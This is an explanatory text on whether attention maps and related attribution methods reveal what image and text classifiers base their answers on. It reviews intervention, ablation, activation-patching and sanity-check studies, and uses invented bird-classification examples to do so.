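Testing every combination of parts would reveal the complete two-of-three rule, but even that might not show which parts an answer was based on. One model might count the visible parts and answer "wren" if there are at least two. Another might check the bill and the stripe first, and check the tail only if one of them is missing. The two models give the same answer for every photograph, so covering parts of the bird can't distinguish them. Yet when all three parts are visible, the tail contributes to the first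 model's answer but not to the second's. A researcher has to change something inside a network to find out which model it resembles.

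## Changing the attention to see whether the classification follows

If a researcher hides a wren's bill in a photograph, the network loses the content of the bill patches and also redistributes its attention over the rest of the bird. Either change could lower the wren score. To isolate the effect of the attention pattern, the researcher has to leave the photograph unchanged, overwrite the attention weights inside the network and hold the value vectors fixed.

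In the first wren example, the bill, wing and twig had values of 2, 1 and 0 for the wren score, and the network's weights gave a score of 1.6. Making the three weights equal lowers the score to (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1. The network's own weighting therefore adds 0.6 to the score that equal weights would give.

### The debate over text models

The best-known experiments of this kind used networks that process text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied a BiLSTM, which processes a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention step takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a last layer turns the average into an answer. Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights.

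Jain and Wallace first shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. They then searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. For many texts, the search came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on the word "waste" and the adversarial weights on "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. Shuffling the weights for this review typically changed the output by 0.006.

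Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting attended words as the reason for a prediction is misleading, but they found exceptions. When a model had predicted diabetes from a hospital summary, changing the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words nearly determine the diagnosis. Attention also agreed much better with gradients in a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.65 for that network and 0.37 for the BiLSTM, which mixes information between words before the attention step.

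Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some of the weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's answer changed. In 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the highest weight changed the answer of one of their main models but removing a random weight didn't. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed it.

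They then removed weights one after another until the model's answer changed, starting either with the largest weights or with those that had the largest gradients. In every model that mixed information between words, removing weights by gradient was the quicker way to change the answer at least 1.6 times as often as removing them by size. This would be expected if large weights often fall on vectors that contribute little, like the wing with weight 0.8 in the earlier comparison with the bill.

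In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that a network's attention weights come from a trained component that works together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, so perhaps no trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one, so finding an alternative doesn't refute the original.

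Wiegreffe and Pinter commented that attention doesn't explain a classification that doesn't need it, and some of the tasks hardly needed it. When they trained the network with equal weights on all words, its F1 score (a measure of classification performance from 0 to 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news articles.

To find realistic alternatives, they trained a whole second network to give the same predictions as the first while keeping its attention different. For each text, training minimised

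$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where the first term is the distance between the two networks' predictions, the second is the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. The method worked. On film reviews, a network with an average divergence of 0.405 from the original had an F1 score of 0.906, and the original's was 0.902. But making the attention more different cost more in matching predictions than the text-by-text search had suggested.

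Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave different sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word separately and has to use the weights it receives. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
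| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, while the adversarial ones did worse than equal weights on two. This is good evidence that trained attention finds informative words. But like attention transfer, this test measures how useful the weights are to another network. Jain and Wallace's experiment tests more directly whether the original network's answer depended on its weights.

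The objection about unrealistic weights still matters, because a network may respond oddly to a pattern it never produces. Failing to find a realistic alternative wouldn't settle the question either. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the trained adversary didn't produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks. But *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the adversary also has to copy the first network's mistakes, which may push it towards similar attention.

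### What carries over to vision transformers

The problem of mixed information carries over, probably in a stronger form, because the patches of a vision transformer exchange information in every layer.

Different attention weights can also give the same answer wherever many patches hold similar content. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) set randomly chosen attention weights to zero, and ImageNet accuracy changed very little with up to half of them removed. This is a milder test than moving all the weight from the bird to the sky would be, because a random half of the weights still covers every part of the bird.

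Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that a two-class classifier reduces each text to a single number, which many different weightings can reproduce. Reproducing the scores of 1,000 classes is harder, although the label stays "wren" as long as that class has the highest score.

The biggest difference is that a vision transformer has many heads, and residual connections that carry the class token's earlier content past each of them, while in the simplest text models all the information the last layer receives about the text passes through one attention step. If changing one head's pattern doesn't change the classification, other heads may have supplied the same information. Changing a pattern in an early layer also changes the vectors from which later layers compute their patterns. Serrano and Smith didn't test multiple heads or lower layers, and warned that both might behave differently.

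### Replacing learned attention

Rao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification*, brought this kind of replacement to the recognition of bird species, cars and aircraft. Their model is a convolutional network that computes 32 attention maps from its features and uses each map to weight those features. If $X$ stands for the features, $A$ for the learned maps and $\bar A$ for replacement maps, the effect of attention on the class scores $Y$ is

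$$Y_{\text{effect}} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar A}\big[\,Y(A, X) - Y(\bar A, X)\,\big]$$

The features are the same in both terms, so any difference must come from the maps.

The choice of $\bar A$ determines what the comparison tests. *Uniform* maps give every place the average weight, which tests whether selecting places helps. *Random* maps select places without regard to the image. *Reversed* maps give the most weight to the places that had the least. *Shuffled* maps come from other images, so they are realistic patterns that belong to the wrong image.

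Rao and colleagues used the effect mainly to train better networks. They rewarded a network when its own attention maps led to the right class more clearly than the replacement maps did. The table shows each trained network's accuracy with its own attention maps.

| Replacement during training | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Random | 90.6% | 95.5% | 94.2% |
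| Uniform | 90.2% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Shuffled | 90.4% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Reversed | 89.2% | 94.1% | 93.2% |

Rao and colleagues suggest that reversed maps didn't help because they are too easy to beat. With random replacements, the overlap between the attended area and a box around the bird rose from 54.2% to 67.4%.

These results show that a network can learn to depend more usefully on its attention. They don't show how much an ordinary network depends on it, because this training rewards dependence. To measure that, a researcher would apply the same formula to a network trained without replacement maps.

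Even a large effect wouldn't show that the pattern represents a category. In the example, equal weights lower the wren score from 1.6 to 1.0 for the wren and raise it from −0.6 to about −0.17 for the robin, whose values are −1, 0.5 and 0. The pattern affects the score for both birds, but it can't distinguish them because it is the same for both.

### Removing heads

More often, researchers remove a head. They set its output to zero, replace it with the head's average output over many images, or insert its output for some other image. Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that using an average reduces the risk of creating activity that never occurs in normal operation. All three methods remove both the head's pattern and the content it collected, so they can't show which of the two mattered.

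Removing a component can also do damage unrelated to what it computed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They replaced the output of a whole attention block with its average, and compared the damage with that from a control that scrambled the same change across channels. The control disturbs the network by the same amount at the same place, but no longer matches what the block computed.

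In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the control did, so the content of some blocks clearly mattered. In Swin-T, the largest difference was 1.0 point. In the smallest MambaVision, which combines attention with another way of passing information between patches, the average difference was close to zero. Removing any one of its blocks lowered accuracy only slightly, and any disturbance of the same size would have caused most of that drop.

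A block can matter even if removing it alone has a small effect. When Kousar and Zia removed all of MambaVision's blocks of one type together, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing each one separately.

Heads can hide each other's effects in the same way. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about pictures that conflict with what the models have learned about the world. Removing a group of heads that favoured the learned answer changed many of the models' answers. In 85.5% of these cases in Qwen-VL 7B, removing any one head from the group was not enough to change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Single removals still reduced the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so it's worth recording the scores as well as the final answer.

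Several recent studies therefore remove many heads at once. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) removed a random quarter of the 384 heads in video transformers, repeated this 3,000 times, and estimated each head's importance from the resulting losses in accuracy. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that removing single heads made no significant difference for most examples, so it removed 75% of the heads at a time.

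Some heads even reduce performance. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that removing one of the 144 heads in a CLIP image encoder improved average recall in an image-retrieval task by up to 1.2%.

### How other heads compensate

Suppose a model scores "wren" 4 points above "sparrow", and head A contributes 3 of those points. Removing A should reduce the lead to 1. But if head B, in a later layer, compensates by adding 2 points, the lead falls only to 3, and A seems a third as important as it is. Researchers call this *self-repair*, or the Hydra effect. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) suggests that self-repair is the likely reason some heads made little difference when removed, even though their visualised output closely resembled the input image.

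Heads that take over when others are removed can be hard to identify beforehand. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined the language model GPT-2 small, in which eight heads are known backups for three main ones. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each from the intact model barely separated the backups from other heads, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

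*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that such heads repair anything and argues that they oppose the main heads all along. In the wren example, the lead would also fall from 4 to 3 if B had always been subtracting 2 points in response to A and stopped when A disappeared.

Either way, measuring A's *direct* contribution requires holding the other heads' outputs at their original values while removing A or replacing its attention pattern. Otherwise, a pattern could matter a great deal and still seem to have no effect.

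### Inserting activations from another image

A more precise method, activation patching, inserts part of the network's processing of one image into its processing of another. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher chooses two inputs that get different answers, runs the network on the "clean" one and stores an activation. The researcher then runs it on the "corrupted" one with the stored activation in place and measures how far the answer moves. If $D$ is the lead of the clean answer over the other, a common measure is

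$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If a wren photograph gives a lead of +4 and a sparrow photograph gives −4, an insertion that raises the sparrow photograph's lead to 0 has a recovery of 0.5.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used this method on a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. They paired images of two shapes with copies missing one shape. In the middle layers, they replaced the remaining shape's vector in the one-shape image with the same shape's vector from the two-shape image. This changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though linear decoders recovered the count poorly from such vectors. In the last layers, decoders recovered the count from the shapes' vectors with over 90% accuracy, but inserting those vectors no longer changed the answer.

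The class token showed a similar mismatch. Decoders could read the count from it by the middle layers, but inserting the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that later attention steps were still adding information to it. They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. The images were very artificial, since every shape filled whole patches, but the result suggests that the species could be decoded from an attention pattern in a layer where that information no longer affects the answer.

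In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections that a vision transformer needs to recognise a particular class. They made corrupted images with a program that erases the object and fills in the background. They then replaced the contribution along one connection at a time with its counterpart from the corrupted image, and discarded the connection if the class score hardly changed. The remaining connections, or "circuit", preserved most of the accuracy and were up to ten times smaller than the circuits that earlier methods found.

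Żukowska and colleagues describe their circuits as showing how a network routes information. But each connection from a head carries the head's whole output, so a circuit could be specific to wrens even if the attention patterns were the same for sparrows. Huang and Chang didn't isolate the attention pattern either, because their insertions replaced entire vectors.

### Swapping patterns and values

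A researcher can separate the effect of the attention pattern from that of the values by combining the pattern from one photograph with the values from another. Suppose one photograph shows a wren and the other a sparrow in the same pose and place. For each photograph, the researcher records the class token's attention weights in every head at one layer, along with the value vectors and everything else the class token already carries. The researcher then runs the rest of the network on all four combinations, pairing the attention weights from each photograph with the remaining contents from each. The numbers in this invented example are the wren score minus the sparrow score.

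| | Wren values | Sparrow values |
|---|---|---|
| **Wren pattern** | +4 | −3 |
| **Sparrow pattern** | +3 | −4 |

Changing the values from sparrow to wren raises the score difference by 7, from −4 to +3 with the sparrow pattern and from −3 to +4 with the wren pattern. Changing the pattern from sparrow to wren raises it by only 1 with either set of values. When the pattern and values come from different species, the model's answer matches the values.

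The birds have to be in the same place in both photographs, or the sparrow's pattern might fall on a twig instead of the wren. The researcher should also swap patterns between two photographs of wrens. If that also lowers the score by a point, the one-point drop with the sparrow's pattern has nothing to do with species.

Swapping the class token's weights also leaves out attention between patches, which may matter because Li and colleagues found that attention transfer worked poorly when every position had to use the same averaged weights. If the researcher also swaps the weights between patches, the values in later layers change, so the "wren values" there partly reflect the sparrow's pattern. The researcher can hold the later values at their recorded levels to measure the swap's direct effect, or let them change to measure its total effect.

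The example is evidence against the claim that the network answered "wren" because it attended to this bird differently than to a sparrow, but it doesn't rule out that the network relied on the bill. Both attention patterns may be strongest on the bill, in which case swapping them changes little and the bill's content decides the answer. Uniform weights would better test whether concentrating attention on the bill mattered. A drop in the lead from +4 to +1 would show that it did.

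The example counts more strongly against the claim that the pattern *represents wrens*, because the network gets the pattern typical of wrens and still answers "sparrow". Even if a decoder could read the species from the pattern, that information would have little influence on the answer, so the pattern would hardly meet the criterion of use.

Now suppose the two mixed results are reversed, with −3 for the sparrow pattern on wren values and +3 for the wren pattern on sparrow values. Changing the pattern then shifts the score difference by 7, and changing the values shifts it by 1. In that case, the network answered "wren" largely because of how it attended, and the pattern would be a serious candidate for a representation of wrens.

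The attention pattern might still only be selecting evidence, as in the treecreeper example, so the researcher should repeat the swap with a bird that has no wren-like parts. Patterns from wrens in other poses should also move the answer towards "wren", if the species matters rather than one particular arrangement of attention weights.

Averages can hide a third kind of result. Suppose the sparrow pattern lowers the wren photograph from +4 to 0, but the wren pattern leaves the sparrow photograph at −4. The pattern's effect is 4 with wren values and 0 with sparrow values, for an average of 2. We would expect this if the pattern *routes* information, because attending to the place where a wren has its distinguishing feature can help only if the feature is there.

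## Checking the tests on models whose basis is known

Any test of an attention map can give a wrong result, and with an ordinary photograph nobody would notice, because nobody knows what the network based its answer on. People then tend to judge the map by their own expectations. A birdwatcher, for example, will find a map convincing if it is brightest on the wren's bill, whether or not the network used the bill.

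Expert judgement has the same weakness. In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) had medical experts draw boxes around the disease in 50 images from each of four datasets. The researchers then checked how often the brightest point of a vision transformer's last-layer attention map fell inside the box. For colon polyps, it did in 96% of images when the network was trained only on these medical images, but in only 36% when it was first trained on ImageNet's labels. Yet the second network was more accurate (99.7% against 96.0%). It may have relied on something outside the box, or it may have collected information about the polyp from a patch elsewhere, as networks with high-norm patches do, and the boxes can't show which.

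It is safer to try a test first where the researcher already knows what the result should be. Researchers can arrange this in three main ways.

### Randomizing the network

The output of an edge detector, which uses no neural network, looks much like some published explanations of networks. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether saliency maps change when a network loses what it has learned. In *cascading randomization*, they replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the last layer and working back towards the first, and made a new map after each step. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

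Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the photograph, was harder to judge because the shape of a junco stayed visible after several blocks had been randomized, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals.

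The first step of the cascade randomizes the class vectors. This can't change an attention map, because the network computes its last attention weights before it compares the class token with those vectors. The map correctly shows the unchanged attention pattern, even though the network's answers are now random.

Later work found that a method can fail this check even when its maps are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that a handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its picture. An untrained network may respond to it too, so similar maps from the trained and untrained networks could both be correct. When they trained a network to detect whether half of the digit was missing, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks.

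Methods can also pass for a bad reason, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed. A common measure of how similar two maps $A$ and $B$ are contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so they count as very different and pass easily. Guided backpropagation did badly on randomization, but it did much better than plain gradients when Binder and colleagues hid parts of the image in the order given by each map.

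They also found that randomizing the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch won't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. Residual connections also carry information past a randomized layer. Vision transformers have these connections throughout, so their maps before and after randomization should be somewhat similar.

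The check can therefore expose a method that ignores the network, but passing it is only weak evidence that a method's maps show what the network uses. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a lot under randomization and suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This is too strong, because maps of pure noise would have changed just as much.

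### Planting a cue

Suppose a researcher adds a small red dot to every training photograph of a wren and to no others. The network will probably learn to classify photographs with the dot as wrens. The researcher can confirm this by adding the dot to photographs of robins and removing it from photographs of wrens. If the classifications change with the dot, their basis is known, and a good test should find it.

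A map might still be bright on the dot because the dot stands out. To check this, the researcher needs a second network, trained on pictures in which the dot is equally common in every class. If the class token gives the dot 30% of its attention in the first network and 28% in the second, the map mostly shows where the dot is, whether or not the network uses it to classify the picture.

Yona and Greenfeld ran a similar comparison. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. One network learned to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. For the same picture, the maps highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In another experiment, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Maps for the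 trained network highlighted that photograph, while maps for an untrained network highlighted both.

These results are encouraging, but Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, and the maps came from gradient methods applied to convolutional networks, not from attention. Some of their pictures also had no added shape. For those pictures, the first network's correct answer depended on the shape being absent, which no highlighted region can show.

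The same approach can check the tests that change attention weights inside a network. In the stripped-down model with one query per class and a shared scoring vector, swapping the attention weights of "wren" and "sparrow" must swap their scores. In a network where all attention weights are fixed and equal, swapping attention patterns between photographs must have no effect. A swapping procedure that doesn't give both results contains an error.

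### Birds with removable parts

In real photographs, it is hard to remove a beak without leaving a hole or a grey square. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this by generating pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail, and the program can leave out any of these parts. In half of the 50,000 training pictures, between zero and five parts were removed at random. If a bird was incomplete, any species with all of its remaining parts counted as a correct answer. A missing beak was therefore not unusual for the trained network.

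Hesse and colleagues measure how much a part matters by removing it and recording how far the score for the correct species falls. They rank the five parts once by this drop and once by their brightness in the map. The map's *correctness* is $(1+\rho)/2$, averaged over the test pictures, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rankings. *Completeness* combines several checks, such as whether the network's prediction stays the same when only the parts the map marks as important remain. *Contrastivity* tests whether maps for two other species highlight the parts that each species shares with the bird in the picture, and guessing would score 0.5. The table gives results for a Base-size vision transformer with 98% accuracy.

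| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | cannot be computed |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Rollout's correctness of 0.76 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.52, so it ranks the parts far better than chance but often puts some in the wrong order. Its small lead over the method of Chefer and colleagues may be due to chance variation in training, since other correctness scores for this type of network differed by 0.02 to 0.03 between two training runs. Rollout has no contrastivity score because it gives the same map for every species. Grad-CAM did no better than guessing on contrastivity.

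The correctness score assumes that each part acts separately, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may not be true of the real network. In the earlier two-of-three example, this method would assign zero importance to the bill, stripe and tail, so a perfect map of the network's basis would score poorly.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

A much larger comparison, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026), applied 13 methods to eight trained networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout. Nobody knows the basis for these photographs. The study measured faithfulness, localization, stability, how concentrated the maps were, and computing time.

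The first three columns of the table show how often a map's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. The last column shows how much the vision transformer's map changed when the photograph changed slightly, so lower is better. EfficientViT-B2 is a transformer whose attention formula has no softmax and takes less compute.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | EfficientViT-B2 | Instability |
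|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 1.94 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | 0.93 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Rollout | – | 0.64 | – | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 17.18 |

Among the 11 methods that work on all eight networks, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a photograph, had the best average rank for localization. But the rankings were not consistent across networks. The rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.35, and it was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. A method that works well on a convolutional network may therefore fail on a transformer.

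The localization scores are also less impressive than they look, because a random pixel falls inside the box 61% of the time. Nishankar and colleagues therefore measured how much of a map's brightness lay within the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18 on this measure, and none of the six methods they tested scored above 0.60. One of their two faithfulness measures couldn't distinguish the methods.

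Rollout was the most stable method on the vision transformer, but its localization was barely better than chance. A nearly flat map is stable because it has little to change, so stability alone doesn't show that a method is good. On the bird pictures, rollout was slightly better than Grad-CAM at ranking the parts the network used, but here Grad-CAM was far better at pointing to the object. The pictures and networks differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to treat localization as a substitute for a known basis.

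### Looking for cues that nobody planted

Networks also learn accidental cues from ordinary training photographs, such as a watermark that is common in one class. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, look for them by discarding one patch at a time. The influence $\Delta_k$ of patch $k$ is how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls without it. They then compare the patches outside a box around the object with those inside:

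$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k\,\text{outside}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k\,\text{inside}} \Delta_k}$$

A second index, A-TSI, uses averages instead of maxima. A value above 1 means that patches outside the box had more influence.

Three Base-size vision transformers all classified the same 26,317 ImageNet photographs correctly. On these photographs, the average M-TSI was 0.35 for DINO, 0.64 for a network trained with labels and 0.68 for MAE. Some high values came from watermarks, and others came from classes with small objects, such as pucks and ping-pong balls, where the networks relied on the surroundings.

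Discarding each of the 196 patches in turn takes 196 extra runs per photograph, so Kang and colleagues checked whether attention maps could replace those runs. They recalculated both indices from the attention weights and correlated the results with the original values.

| Source of the index | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, M-TSI | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Attention, A-TSI | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
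| Grad-CAM, M-TSI | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM, A-TSI | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Attention was a reasonable substitute only for DINO. Even for DINO, a high correlation means only that the two methods agree on how much a network relies on the surroundings. They could still highlight different parts of the bird.

Discarding patches isn't a proven standard either. Kang and colleagues didn't test their indices on cues they knew the networks used. As a partial check, they added noise inside and outside the object and recorded which did more damage. For 60% to 80% of images, depending on the network and index, the two approaches agreed on whether the network relied mainly on the surroundings. Discarding single patches can also miss a watermark that covers several, since the remaining patches may be enough for the network to recognise it. Planting watermarks of different sizes would show how serious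 this problem is.

### A breast scan from map to verdict

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a model to sort breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". A vision transformer processes each slice of the scan, and a second transformer combines the slices. To make an attention map of the whole scan, they multiplied the last-layer attention within each slice by the attention that the second transformer gave to that slice.

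For one malignant scan, most of the maps highlighted the lesion, which might suggest that the model recognised the cancer by its lesion. The model was right on only 57% of test scans, but this doesn't show whether it used the lesion here, because a model can do so in one scan and still be wrong about others.

Poolpol and colleagues then ran deletion and insertion tests on 116 scans. They first covered patches with a fixed brightness, as many studies do. With black squares, no method did clearly better than removing patches at random. They then masked the patches inside the transformer's attention steps, so that the remaining patches received no information from them.

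| Order of patches | Deletion, black squares (lower is better) | Deletion, masking (lower is better) | Insertion, masking (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | not reported | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Rollout | not reported | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | not reported | 0.475 | 0.528 |

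With masking, last-layer attention clearly beat the random order on deletion, but the confidence intervals overlapped on insertion. Grad-CAM did best when it could use the class, but lost most of its advantage when Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes. Comparing class-specific Grad-CAM maps directly with an attention map, which is the same for every class, is therefore unfair.

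The attended patches seem to affect the model's output, but it is unproven that the model called this scan malignant because of the lesion. A map that marked the whole breast and left out the empty background would probably also beat a random order, and the scores are averages that include scans with no lesion. A researcher could test the claim by masking the lesion and comparing the drop in confidence with the drop from masking equally large areas of healthy tissue in the same breast. Training a model on scans with a planted marker would also show whether masking can find a known basis in this kind of model.

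Other medical studies disagree about which kind of map to trust. Chung and colleagues found Grad-CAM much worse than attention maps at matching experts' boxes. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found Grad-CAM with DINO the most faithful combination for blood cell and breast ultrasound images. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things, since a map can match the experts' boxes without being faithful to the model, and vice versa.

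### From one strong cue to many weak ones

A planted dot is an easy case for these tests because it is small, always looks the same and determines the answer by itself. But a network may recognise a real wren from many weak cues, including its colour, posture and surroundings.

A single strong planted cue is much easier to find than many weak natural ones. Suppose a network starts with a score of −2 for "wren" and converts the final score $s$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. In one version, a planted dot adds 6, and in another, twelve natural cues add 0.5 each. Both versions end with a score of 4 and a probability of 0.98. Removing the dot lowers the probability to 0.12, while removing one natural cue lowers it only to 0.97. A test that easily finds the dot could therefore miss all twelve natural cues, even though removing eight of them together would lower the probability to 0.50. Measuring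 scores instead of probabilities helps, but each natural cue still has only a twelfth of the dot's effect.

Failure on a planted cue is therefore more informative than success. If a method can't find a dot that decides the answer, there is little reason to trust it to find the plumage markings that identify a wren. A method that finds the dot may still miss cues that are weak, that matter only in combination, or that have no single location, such as overall body shape. The invented birds are closer to these harder cases, and none of the methods ranked their parts reliably, even though each bird had only five clearly separate parts.

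Researchers could make these tests more realistic by planting several marks at once, each only a weak cue to the category. For instance, each mark might appear in 60% of wren photographs and 40% of the others, so seeing it would raise the odds of a wren by a factor of only 1.5. The network might ignore some of the marks, so researchers would have to add and remove them, singly and in groups, to measure how much the network relies on each. A method whose results matched those measurements would be more trustworthy on real wrens than one that had only found a red dot.
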